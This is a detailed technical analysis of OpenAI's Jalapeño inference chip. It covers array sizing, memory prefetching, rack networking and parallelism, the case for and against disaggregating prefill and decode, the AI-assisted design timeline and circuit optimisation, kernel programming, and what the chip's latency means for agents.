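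### Awkward shapes

A smaller systolic array can also waste less capacity. A matrix rarely fits the grid exactly, so the software cuts it into tiles and fills the last one with zeros. GPT-OSS 120B uses lists of 2,880 numbers, or 360 per chip when split across eight chips. An array 256 units wide needs two passes, with room for 512 numbers, and wastes 30% of its capacity. An array 64 units wide needs six passes, with room for 384, and wastes 6%.

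Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the chips of the start-up Etched use very large arrays, according to Shan and colleagues. To work efficiently, such chips can need big batches or models whose dimensions are exact multiples of the array's. A company that designs its own models can choose dimensions that fit its chip. Large arrays also reduce data movement, because each number that enters the array takes part in more multiplications.

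Jalapeño supports smaller dimensions, which should make it less sensitive to a model's exact shape. That would help explain why it ran three models OpenAI had not designed it for. OpenAI has not published the size of the chip's arrays, so outsiders cannot calculate how much capacity they waste on a particular model.

### What the design costs

Caches and local memory only help if the data is already there when the core needs it, so Jalapeño depends on prefetching, which means requesting data early. Suppose a read takes half a microsecond. To sustain 240 gigabytes a second, a slice must always have about 120 kilobytes, nearly three times its share of one expert, requested but not yet received. Requesting less leaves the memory idle part of the time, while requesting too much too early can push out data that the core still needs.

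Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. A core can request the attention weights well in advance because they are the same for every token, but it can't do that for the expert weights because the router picks the experts in the middle of each layer. Waiting half a microsecond per layer for the first expert weights would add about 30 microseconds to each DeepSeek token. That is only 2% of the current 1.43 milliseconds per token, but a fifth of the 0.15 milliseconds that the memory reads need, so the wait will matter more as OpenAI removes other delays.

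TechInsights and Shan et al. both consider prefetching less predictable than transfers that software manages explicitly, but OpenAI calls Jalapeño a "clear, predictable programming target". The two descriptions are partly compatible, because programmers know which slice holds a piece of data and how the slices synchronise, but find it harder to know exactly when the data will reach the core.

Poor data placement can also slow the chip. If the software put each of DeepSeek's experts entirely in one slice, at most eight of the 512 slices would be reading expert weights at any moment for a single user, and each would take about 92 microseconds to read its 22 megabytes. Over all the layers, that would add up to more than 5 milliseconds per token, making Jalapeño about as slow as the GB300. With many users, keeping each expert in one place can be better, as it can when operators divide a model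 among chips. The software also has to spread the KV caches evenly as they grow.

Unified memory spares programmers most of this. The hardware spreads data across all the memory modules, and programs run reasonably well even if programmers don't track where the data is. zartbot attributes the GPU's delays to that convenience, but thinks Nvidia made the right tradeoff for a chip that thousands of companies program for many purposes. OpenAI is its own chip's only customer, and uses its own AI models to do much of the tuning.

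Shan and colleagues caution that real programs may not get near a higher theoretical limit. Performance in the early runs depended heavily on software. In less than two weeks, OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds per user while still using A0 silicon.

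## How do thousands of the chips work as one system?

At four bits per weight, DeepSeek R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes, too much for the 232 gigabytes of memory on one Jalapeño chip. Spreading the model over several chips makes it fit and lets them read its weights in parallel, but they then have to exchange results at every layer. The system's performance therefore depends a good deal on the network and on how OpenAI divides the work.

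### Two racks side by side

The basic unit is a pair of racks, whose trays OpenAI named after curry dishes. Shan and colleagues report that the accelerator rack holds 16 "Vindaloo" trays with eight Jalapeño chips each, for a total of 128 chips, and eight "Chana" trays of network switches. The second rack holds 16 "Katsu" trays, one beside each Vindaloo. Each Katsu has two AMD EPYC processors and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. Eight cables connect each Katsu to its Vindaloo across the front of the racks, presumably one per chip.

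The host memory could help with agents because a server can store the caches of waiting sessions there. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek R1's cache for an 8,192-token prompt at roughly 500 megabytes. At that rate, the median AgentX prompt of 142,016 tokens needs 8.7 gigabytes, and one Katsu has room for about 170 such sessions. For a model with a larger cache, such as Llama 3 70B, it has room for about 30. The eight chips on the matching tray have about 1.9 terabytes of their own memory, so using the host as well would give caches less than twice the space.

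### Two networks

Two Ethernet networks connect the chips. The local network joins the 128 chips in a rack, and each chip can simultaneously send and receive 600 gigabytes a second in each direction. The global network joins up to 2,048 chips across 16 racks, at 200 gigabytes a second per chip. Engineers call both "scale-up" networks, meaning they are fast enough for the chips to work on one model together.

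Nvidia's GB300 rack has a faster network inside and usually a much slower one outside, by the figures that Patel and colleagues give:

| | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips on the fast network | 128 | 72 |
| Speed per chip, each way | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Speed per chip between racks, each way | 200 GB/s | 50–100 GB/s |
| Drop in speed outside the rack | 3× | 9× or more |

The local network uses six Tomahawk 6 switch chips from Broadcom, each of which handles 102.4 terabits a second. In bits, a Jalapeño chip's 600 gigabytes a second is 4.8 terabits, so the sums match exactly:

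128 chips × 4.8 Tb/s = 614.4 Tb/s = 6 switches × 102.4 Tb/s

Every chip connects to all six switches, so a message between any two chips in the rack passes through only one switch. Because the switches have no spare capacity, OpenAI could not add a 129th chip at full speed without more switches.

Sources disagree about the speed of the lanes, the electrical channels that carry the data. Each chip has 32 lanes, 24 for the local network and eight for the global one. Shan and colleagues list them as 800-gigabit lanes, but 24 of those would carry 2,400 gigabytes a second, four times the local network's speed. OpenAI confirmed 200-gigabit links after its talk, according to Tom's Hardware's Hot Chips report, and 24 lanes at that speed carry exactly the local network's 600 gigabytes a second. The 800 figure may have been confused with the total for all 32 lanes, which is 800 gigabytes a second.

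Each of the rack's 128 chips can send 1.6 terabits a second to other racks, for a total of 204.8 terabits a second. Shan and colleagues think each of the two global switch trays contains two Tomahawk 6 switch chips, which would give the rack 409.6 terabits a second of switching capacity. Half of that capacity would connect to the 128 chips over copper, and half would leave the rack over optical fibre, so all 128 could send at full speed at once.

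They also think the fibres run through optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data. These switches add hardly any delay, but they hold each connection until software changes it, so they suit chips that exchange data with the same other chips for a long time.

OpenAI calls the arrangement a "half-flattened" two-level Clos topology. A Clos network has layers of switches that offer several routes between any two points. "Half-flattened" probably refers to the local network, which needs only one layer, while a message to another rack passes through a global switch at each end.

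### What 2,048 chips are for

A full system has 432 tebibytes of memory and can do 27 exaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, or 27 billion billion operations a second, according to ServeTheHome. That is far more than today's open models need. Shan and colleagues see the extra capacity as a way to prepare for future models that might have 10 to 20 trillion parameters, or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. They consider the extra capacity cheap, since the scale-up network accounts for only about 10% of the system's cost.

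The weights of a 20-trillion-parameter model would fit in just one of the 16 racks. At four bits per parameter, they take up 10 terabytes, about a third of the rack's memory. At DeepSeek's rate, the cache for a 4-million-token session takes up about 240 gigabytes, slightly more than one chip's memory, so about 80 such sessions would fill the rest of the rack. A model that large would probably need more cache per token than DeepSeek does, in which case the rack would hold fewer sessions.

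The largest Jalapeño group in the published benchmark runs had 32 chips, so those runs used only part of the local network. There are no public measurements of the global network.

### Why tensor parallelism gets the faster network

In tensor parallelism, each chip computes only part of every sum. An operation called an all-reduce then adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total. No chip can continue until the slowest one has contributed. Patel and colleagues count up to two all-reduces per layer, or about 120 for every token DeepSeek generates.

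In expert parallelism, each chip would hold 32 of DeepSeek's 256 experts in an eight-chip system, or two in a 128-chip system. After the router picks eight experts for a token, the token's data goes to the chips that hold them, and the results come back. These all-to-all exchanges are harder to coordinate than an all-reduce, but they carry less data, because a token goes to eight experts no matter how many chips there are.

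The difference grows with the size of the group. DeepSeek represents a token's current state with 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Suppose that the system has 32 tokens in progress for every chip. In a standard all-reduce, each chip sends nearly twice the amount of data it is adding up, so the traffic works out as follows:

| Data each chip sends per layer | 8 chips, 256 tokens | 64 chips, 2,048 tokens |
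|---|---:|---:|
| Tensor parallelism, two all-reduces | 12.8 MB | 116 MB |
| Expert parallelism, out and back | 6.4 MB | 7.2 MB |

With 64 chips, tensor parallelism would spend about 190 microseconds per layer on this traffic even at 600 gigabytes a second, or nearly 12 milliseconds per token. Expert parallelism would need about 36 microseconds per layer at 200 gigabytes a second, or roughly 2 milliseconds per token. It therefore makes sense to keep tensor parallelism in small groups on the fastest links and spread expert parallelism across more chips. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI assigned its two networks this way. Patel and colleagues recommend much the same for GPUs, with tensor parallelism inside a server and expert parallelism between servers.

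Spreading the experts across many chips helps when the system is busy. Jalapeño needs a batch of about 7,000 tokens for DeepSeek's experts to keep its arithmetic units busy. If that batch comes from 7,000 users with 9,000-token requests, their caches take up nearly 4 terabytes, which is twice the memory of an eight-chip tray but only an eighth of a full rack's. With the experts spread over all 128 chips in the rack, each chip would serve only about 55 users.

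For a single user, bandwidth hardly matters. Sending one token's 14 kilobytes at 600 gigabytes a second takes about 0.02 microseconds, while Jalapeño spends 23 microseconds on a whole DeepSeek layer. The fixed delay of starting and finishing each exchange is much longer than the transfer itself. Patel and colleagues found the same on Nvidia's hardware, where B300 servers joined by the slower InfiniBand network performed as well as a GB300 rack when there were few users. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI prioritised low delay for both kinds of traffic.

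### The case for separating prefill from decode

OpenAI's most contentious system decision was to run prefill, drafting and decode on the same chips. On a shared chip, prefill for a long new prompt delays answers already in progress. Software can shorten the delays by splitting the prompt into chunks and running decode steps between them, but the phases still compete for the same hardware.

Disaggregation removes that conflict by giving each phase its own group of chips. The prefill group copies each finished KV cache over the network to the decode group. Operators can choose the batch size and how to divide the model separately for each group. Patel and colleagues write that Together AI, a company that serves open models, also separates the first prompt of a conversation from later ones, which shortens the wait for the first token.

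Unlike Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's MI355X gained from disaggregation only with large batches in the February benchmarks, probably because its software was less mature. Shan and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI didn't use disaggregation, since it helps both rivals so much.

The two groups don't have to use the same kind of chip. Nvidia sells Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 accelerators called LPUs, as a dedicated low-latency system to use alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, says the LPUs take over the expert part of decode and keep its data in SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. This frees the GPUs' larger memory for KV caches. Total throughput is lower, though, because SRAM is expensive and takes up a lot of chip space.

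### What happens when the traffic changes

OpenAI's main objection is that the balance between prefill and decode doesn't stay put. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this can cost. A company has 100 identical chips. In the afternoon, people mostly summarise long documents, and each request needs 3 seconds of one chip's time for prefill and 1 second for decode. The company gives 75 chips to prefill and 25 to decode, and splitting the phases makes every chip 20% more productive. The number of requests it can serve per second is then:

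1.2 × the smaller of (75 ÷ prefill seconds) and (25 ÷ decode seconds)

A single pool of 100 chips without the 20% gain serves 25 requests a second as long as each request needs 4 seconds in total. By evening, people are asking short questions that need long answers:

| Chip time per request | One shared pool | Fixed split | Idle chips in the split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 s prefill, 1 s decode | 25 per second | 30 per second | 0 |
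| 2.8 s prefill, 1.2 s decode | 25 per second | 25 per second | 17 |
| 2 s prefill, 2 s decode | 25 per second | 15 per second | 50 |
| 1 s prefill, 3 s decode | 25 per second | 10 per second | 67 |

The split loses its advantage once decode grows from 25% of the work to 30%. In the last row, 67 chips sit idle while requests queue for the other pool. A larger gain from splitting would widen the range in which it helps. If splitting made the chips 50% more productive, decode could grow to 37.5% of the work before the shared pool matched the split.

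Swings this large are realistic. For DeepSeek R1 on the 8k/1k workload, Patel and colleagues list set-ups with four prefill groups per decode group for maximum throughput, and one prefill group per four decode groups for speed. The requests are the same size in both, so a change in how fast users want their answers is enough to reverse the ratio. Caching also shifts the ratio, since a server that already holds most of a prompt has little prefill to do. Shan and colleagues expect bigger changes over a chip's years in service, like those that came with reasoning models and then with agents.

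OpenAI pointed out in its talk that an idle accelerator still uses power to run its memory and network links. Jalapeño switches off the parts that a phase doesn't need, so it powers the memory and links of one chip rather than two.

If both pools use the same GPU, operators can reduce the problem by moving chips from one pool to the other. They have to predict demand, let current requests finish and perhaps load the model in a different layout, so this works better for slow daily changes than for sudden ones. It doesn't work when the pools contain different kinds of hardware, because an accelerator built for decode can't take over a backlog of prefill.

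The 8k/1k test uses a fixed mix of input and output, so engineers can tune a split system for exactly that mix. Jalapeño led anyway, but the results don't show how much OpenAI gains from a shared pool when traffic varies.

### The cost of moving the cache

OpenAI's other objection is that a split system has to send every request's KV cache across the network. For DeepSeek, this seems to be the weaker argument. Moving 500 megabytes of cache between Nvidia's racks takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, a small fraction of the roughly 3.6 seconds that the GB300's fastest answer took with multi-token prediction. The traffic wouldn't overload Jalapeño's network either. At peak throughput, each chip reads about 12,200 input tokens a second, which produce about 0.75 gigabytes of cache, less than half a percent of what the global network can carry.

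Cache transfers are more noticeable in long agent sessions. Moving the 8.7-gigabyte cache of a median AgentX prompt would take 90 to 170 milliseconds over Nvidia's outside network and about 45 over Jalapeño's global network. A well-designed system can avoid resending the whole cache at every turn if both pools keep a copy, but that uses twice the memory. Shan and colleagues accept that moving some caches can be worthwhile if it keeps more chips busy, even though it uses some power and adds some delay. The transfer also adds a possible point of failure.

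Drafting is harder to move to separate chips than prefill, because the cache crosses the network once per request, while a draft model has to exchange tokens with the large model on every pass. If each pass produces five tokens, a 1,000-token answer takes 200 passes. At an assumed 0.1 milliseconds per round trip, separate pools would add 20 milliseconds, more than moving the cache adds in the 8k/1k case. That delay would offset part of the time drafting saves, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep the draft model and the large model on the same chips, whatever it does with prefill.

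### When splitting still wins

Shan and colleagues think that disaggregation can still be the better choice when demand is large, stable and predictable, particularly on GPUs that need big batches of one kind of work to run efficiently. Large demand helps because random variation evens out. If requests arrive independently, a pool that averages 100 at a time will often be 10% above or below that average, while one that averages 10,000 will usually be within 1 or 2%. OpenAI has enough users for that. But large numbers don't even out changes that affect everyone at once, such as the end of the working day or the launch of a new agent.

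*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that data centres should combine several kinds of processors, memory and networks, because agents differ so much in how much arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity they need. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. Combining hardware works well if the differences are between steady workloads, such as a coding service and a chatbot that each run at a predictable level, because each can have hardware that suits it. If the fleet's mix of work keeps changing, OpenAI's approach is safer. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to OpenAI's situation, because the company has not published how its traffic varies.

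OpenAI can at least reverse its choice easily. Its Jalapeño chips are all the same, so if its traffic became steadier, it could divide them into pools by changing the software.

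## How was the chip designed and programmed so quickly?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that Jalapeño had gone "from design to production in nine months", with help from its own models. "Production" is misleading because the nine months ended at tape-out, when OpenAI sent the finished design to the factory. They started when engineers began writing the circuit code, so they also exclude any earlier work.

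### Nine months or sixteen?

Shan and colleagues count about 16 months to the same tape-out, in November 2025, because they start from the first hires in mid-2024. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the initial RTL (register-transfer level) code, which specifies what a chip's circuits do in each clock cycle. That puts the first code in about February 2025. OpenAI spent the seven months before that building a team and working out the architecture.

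| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first members of the chip team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL code |
| Later in 2025 | RTL freeze, after which the code stops changing |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory; Codex runs on them, then ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results |

It isn't clear when the first chips arrived. In ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's timeline, Codex was running on Jalapeño in early 2026. But Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had spent only three months getting the silicon to work, which suggests the chips arrived in about May. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported on 24 June that testing had begun, which fits the later date better.

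Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, says OpenAI developed the chip in half the usual time. The usual time would then be about 18 months if Roach means the nine months from first code to tape-out, or about 32 months if Roach means the 16 months from the first hire. Tom's Hardware had also called nine months extremely fast for a chip of this kind.

OpenAI's speed was less unusual after tape-out. Nvidia's Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and by late August 2026 Nvidia was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

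### Changing the design until the last day

In a conventional project, architects finish a specification before other engineers write the RTL, verify it and turn it into a physical layout. If someone finds late in the project that the chip needs a different circuit, the engineers have to redo much of that work.

OpenAI settled the specification during the design work rather than beforehand. Its engineers simulated a workload, changed the RTL, measured the effect on area and speed, verified the result and repeated the process. ServeTheHome reports that they were still making major changes on the day of the RTL freeze.

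The chip's designers used XLS, an open-source hardware design toolkit that began at Google. An engineer describes a calculation and specifies how many clock cycles it may take, and XLS divides the work among those cycles. Turning a two-cycle circuit into a three-cycle one may then only require changing a setting, whereas in ordinary RTL an engineer would have to rewrite the circuit by hand.

Late changes are risky because they leave less time to find mistakes, and a serious mistake in the silicon can delay the chip by months. A0 produced all of the benchmark results, so the late changes evidently did no great harm.

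### What AI changed in the circuits

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a paper on how its models improved Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) ("AI Begins to Optimise Its Own 'Brain'"), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives these results:

| Part of the chip | Change in standard-cell area | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
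| Vector unit | about 13% smaller | not given |
| Matrix unit | about 10% smaller | not given |
| One multiplier | about 15% smaller | two clock cycles to one |
| One adder | about 15% smaller | none; still two cycles |

Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, such as a logic gate or a one-bit memory, that design software combines into larger ones. In the vector unit, the models reworked adders, multipliers and number conversions, and changed how the circuits divide their work between clock cycles. In the matrix unit, they redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of low-precision numbers and add up the products. Tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

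Saving area mattered because Jalapeño's compute die is already close to the maximum size. If a matrix unit shrinks by 10%, about 11% more units fit in the same space. The two units occupy only part of the die, though, so the whole chip did not shrink by 10% or 13%.

The faster multiplier did little to speed up answers. At 1.70 gigahertz, one clock cycle lasts 0.59 nanoseconds. Even if a thousand multiplications had to run one after another, saving a cycle on each would cut only 0.6 microseconds from the 23 that Jalapeño takes to run a layer of DeepSeek R1. Finishing in one cycle also removes the need to store a half-finished result between cycles, which may account for some of the saved area.

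At Hot Chips, OpenAI had mentioned a 56% improvement on a multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format. If a circuit has 85% of the original's area and half its delay, the product of area and delay is 57.5% lower. The two results may therefore describe the same multiplier, but this is a guess.

The figure for the vector unit also changed between August and November. In August, Shan and colleagues reported an 8% reduction for what they called the SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") unit. The November figure was 13%. The figure for the matrix unit was 10% both times. The most likely explanation is that the August figures cover the whole area of each unit, while the November ones cover only standard cells. A vector unit also contains memory for the numbers it is working on. If standard cells make up about 60% of its area, shrinking them by 13% makes the unit 8% smaller. A matrix unit is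 nearly all arithmetic, so both ways of measuring would give about 10%. OpenAI may also have counted changes in November that it had left out in August.

### Which models did the work?

Shan and colleagues mention GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models that helped to design the chip, and OpenAI's summary of its November paper mentions GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released both after tape-out, so neither can have helped to design the circuits in A0. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-4o took part in the design from early 2025, which matches the date of the first RTL. ServeTheHome also mentions an internal model, which OpenAI may have started using before the freeze.

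This agrees with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier models helped design the chip and its latest ones help program it. GPT-4o was an old model by the time of tape-out, so the 13% and 10% are weak evidence of what current models could do with the same circuits.

### How engineers check a rewritten circuit

A smaller circuit must still give correct answers. Engineers can test a small circuit on every possible input. A BF16 multiplier takes two 16-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possible pairs, which a simulator can test in 72 minutes at a million pairs a second. But an adder for 32-bit numbers has 18 billion billion possible pairs, which would take the same simulator more than half a million years.

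For larger circuits, engineers use formal equivalence checking, which works roughly like this:

1. The software connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs.
2. It adds a small circuit that outputs 1 whenever their results differ.
3. It tries to prove mathematically that this output can never be 1.
4. If the proof succeeds, the circuits are equivalent. If they are not, the software can produce an input on which they disagree, and an engineer can trace the fault from there.

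The multiplier that went from two cycles to one produces its answers a cycle earlier, so the software has to compare each new result with the old multiplier's result from the following cycle. Engineers also have to make sure that the surrounding circuits are timed for the earlier result. OpenAI's models used tools from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, to run these kinds of checks and to compare the power, speed and area of each version.

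Simulation is easier to set up than a proof but can miss faults. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents an AI agent for research, describes two rounds of simulation on a matrix circuit that the agent had rewritten. The first compared the new RTL with a reference program on random inputs and on edge cases, such as blocks made up entirely of the largest or smallest allowed number. The second repeated part of the test on the finished layout, and every output matched to the last bit. But the new circuit works only if its weights load in exactly eight clock cycles, and the test always loaded them that way. An optimiser searching for savings can easily come to rely on a condition that the test never varies, and the fault appears only when another part of the chip changes that condition.

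Exact equivalence can also be too strict for arithmetic that rounds. If a circuit keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A circuit that adds numbers in a different order may therefore be as good or better and still fail an equivalence check. *ARES* (2026), a system in which language-model agents optimise circuits, checked one such unit for accuracy instead. On 100,000 random blocks in each number format, every output had to be within 0.1% of the result of a much more precise calculation.

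### Does the method work on other chips?

*ARES* also shows how much the starting point matters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a first draft of a unit that multiplies and adds numbers in the MX formats, which include Jalapeño's MXFP4. *ARES* then cut the product of the unit's area, power and delay by 72%, from 174.8 to an average of 49.3. That was still a third worse than the 36.9 achieved by a published, hand-optimised version.

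OpenAI's models had a harder starting point. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Business Insider that they worked on components that engineers had already optimised, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). The models used a lot of computing power to search for better combinations of settings. A 10% improvement on an expert's circuit can therefore be more impressive than a 72% improvement on a rough draft.

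Still, Jalapeño is the first chip from a new team, and its circuits may have had more room for improvement than an established chip company's. AMD's chips are a better test of the method. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD had already optimised heavily, and improved measures of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD has used some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture. On blocks of its next flagship processor, the gains were below 10%. The method seems to work on AMD's chips too, but 14% is the best result on selected blocks and does not mean the whole GPU improved by 14%.

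OpenAI also compared five of its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on average as GPT-6 Astra at improving PicoRV32. All five models did better when they wrote a core from a specification than when they improved an existing one. But a model that starts afresh can leave out features such as performance counters, so a core with a higher score isn't necessarily a better product. OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use chip-design software as a professional engineer would.

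### Programming the chip

A new chip needs kernels before it can do much, and OpenAI had no existing Jalapeño software to build on. Its engineers write the kernels in Gluon, a language OpenAI developed from Triton, its older language for GPU kernels. Triton's compiler controls where most of the data goes, but in Gluon the programmer does, which suits a chip whose 64 core slices each have their own portion of memory.

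Gluon's main tool for this is the layout, a rule that matches each number in a matrix or list to a place in the hardware. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, represents a token's state with 2,880 numbers. If a layout divided them evenly and in order among the 64 slices, each slice would hold 45, and the hundredth number would be in the third slice. When an operation needs the numbers arranged differently from the previous one, the software has to move them. OpenAI worked out a branch of algebra for these layouts, and the software can use it to prove that no number ends up in the wrong place.

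Every core runs the same program on its own part of the data. On a GPU, the hardware usually assigns work as cores become free, but on Jalapeño the programmer assigns it in advance. The program also requests data early and waits for a signal that the data has arrived. Shan and colleagues compare the code to assembly, the lowest-level language that programmers normally use. Some kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

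OpenAI also avoids starting a new kernel for every operation. In a simple set-up, the host processor launches one kernel for attention, another for the router and so on, and each launch adds a short delay. If a model needed ten launches per layer and each took 2 microseconds, the launches alone would take 20 microseconds, almost as long as Jalapeño spends on an entire DeepSeek layer. GPU software reduces this delay by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it.

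Jalapeño runs what OpenAI's engineers call a "gigakernel". According to TechInsights, this single long-running kernel holds the entire inference loop. It takes a token through all the layers, produces the next one and starts again without waiting for the host processor. This makes the software more complex, because one program has to coordinate all the work that separate kernels used to do. TechInsights considers the maturity of the software a weak point.

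OpenAI built a simulator, "chilisim", to test kernels without using scarce engineering samples. It estimates a kernel's speed to within 5% of the speed on real hardware, which is accurate enough to identify a kernel that runs 1.5 times faster than another. It is less useful for choosing between kernels whose speeds differ by 2 or 3%, so the last stage of tuning still needs the chip.

### Three models in two months

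The three open models in the benchmark were not part of OpenAI's original production plan for Jalapeño. Its engineers used Codex with a model called GPT-Astra and had all three running at high performance within two months.

DeepSeek R1 needed the most unfamiliar work because it compresses its keys and values with multi-head latent attention, for which OpenAI had no kernels. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote efficient ones without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. People had guided most of the kernel writing early in the project, but they guided less of it as OpenAI scaled up an internal version of Codex. Codex also ported the 1993 video game Doom to Jalapeño, where it runs at 36 frames a second. The port shows that the chip can run programs very different from a language model.

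Kernel writing suits AI because a computer can test the result. OpenAI starts with a kernel that is correct but slow. An AI system then proposes different ways to place the data, divide the work and time the memory requests. It can compare each version's output with the original's and measure its speed. It can repeat this hundreds of times if necessary, which people find tedious.

For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the versions that OpenAI's experts had written. The gain for the whole model depends on how much of its time goes into those blocks:

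gain for the whole model = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ gain for the blocks)

| Share of time in the improved blocks | Whole model, if they run 1.5× faster | Whole model, if they run 1.8× faster |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 1.15× | 1.22× |
| 60% | 1.25× | 1.36× |
| 80% | 1.36× | 1.55× |

OpenAI has not published the share, and it chose which blocks to report. It also hasn't said how long its experts had spent on their versions, and a first attempt is much easier to beat than one tuned for a year. The chip may already have been using the faster kernels when OpenAI measured the August benchmark results, so these gains can't be added to those results.

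### AI, Broadcom or a clean start?

OpenAI says AI made the nine-month schedule possible by helping engineers explore designs and by shortening the cycle of measurement and verification, but Brockman says the circuit optimisation saved weeks. If a comparable chip takes 18 months from first code to tape-out, OpenAI saved nine months, and a few weeks are a small part of that. AI may have saved more time in verification, but OpenAI has given no figure for it.

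Nvidia has also used AI to design its circuits for years. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes PrefixRL, a system that designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the one standard design software produced. Another Nvidia system, NVCell, does overnight on a single GPU what used to take eight engineers about ten months. If using AI in design were enough to halve a schedule, Nvidia should have seen a similar effect.

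Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives much of the credit to Broadcom, which has spent a decade on advanced packaging and years building custom accelerators for other companies. OpenAI left physical layout and networking to Broadcom, and inexperienced teams can lose a lot of time on both. But Broadcom's help can't be the whole explanation. Meta is also a customer, yet Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer without getting their programmes properly under way. They also credit OpenAI's budget, its pragmatic choices and a very strong team.

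It also helped that OpenAI had no older chips or customers' programs to stay compatible with and needed a chip only for inference. The design is repetitive too, so engineers who have finished one core slice can reuse most of that work for the other 63, which should speed up layout and verification.

Broadcom's experience and the project's narrow scope probably saved more time on the hardware than AI did. The evidence that AI helped is stronger for software, where OpenAI can compare AI-written kernels with those its experts wrote, and where Codex wrote attention kernels that the company had never had. OpenAI's second chip, now in development, will be a better test of how much AI speeds up chip design. The team will have much stronger models than GPT-4o, but it will no longer be free to design from scratch because the new chip has to work with software written for Jalapeño.

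## How much faster would ChatGPT and AI agents become?

An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or roughly 5 tokens a second. The GB300's fastest DeepSeek R1 answer already arrives about 30 times faster than that. At 700 tokens a second, Jalapeño finishes a 1,000-token answer 4 seconds sooner, which makes little difference to someone who takes about three minutes to read it.

The chip's speed matters more in chat when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the user has nothing to read while waiting. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits about 30 seconds at the GB300's top speed and about 7 seconds at Jalapeño's.

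Agents have the most to gain because nobody reads most of what they write. Harris (2026) writes in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that a faster response matters most when it is "repeated across a workflow". Each step needs the result of the previous one, so the agent can't reduce the wait by working on several steps at once.

### Thirty calls in a row

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug with 30 consecutive calls to DeepSeek R1, each the size of a request in OpenAI's test. The shortest latencies OpenAI published were 5.99 seconds on the GB300 and 1.65 seconds on Jalapeño, so the calls would take about 180 seconds on the GB300 and 50 seconds on Jalapeño.

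OpenAI says that such delays "can compound across an entire task". Strictly, they add up, and so do delays that have nothing to do with the chip. Between calls, the agent searches files or runs tests. If that takes 4 seconds each time, close to the median pause in AgentX, it adds 120 seconds on either system. The totals become about 300 seconds and 170, and the 3.6-fold gain shrinks to 1.8. In general:

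speed-up = (GB300 call + tool time) ÷ (Jalapeño call + tool time)

With multi-token prediction, the GB300's calls would take about 3.6 seconds, which reduces the gain further:

| Tool time per call | GB300, 30 calls | Jalapeño, 30 calls | Speed-up | Speed-up if the GB300 uses multi-token prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 s | 180 s | 50 s | 3.6× | 2.2× |
| 1 s | 210 s | 80 s | 2.6× | 1.7× |
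| 4 s | 300 s | 170 s | 1.8× | 1.35× |
| 10 s | 480 s | 350 s | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 30 s | 1,080 s | 950 s | 1.1× | 1.1× |

Jalapeño saves the same 130 seconds in every row, or about a minute if the GB300 uses multi-token prediction. With 4 seconds of tool time, the task would take 120 seconds even on an infinitely fast chip, only 2.5 times faster than on the GB300 with ordinary decoding. Amdahl's law describes this limit.

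Multi-token prediction would speed up Jalapeño too. If it helped Jalapeño as much as the GB300, each call would take about 1 second and the task would take 150 seconds, making Jalapeño 1.5 times as fast as the GB300. OpenAI's more optimistic forecast would raise that to about 1.65 times.

The example assumes that both systems are nearly idle, as they were when OpenAI measured these latencies. It also assumes that every call waits for the previous one, that the server processes each prompt from scratch, and that the agent makes the same calls on both systems. The 4 seconds may be too low as an average, because it is a median and barely reflects the occasional test suite that runs for minutes. If the average is higher, the chip would matter less.

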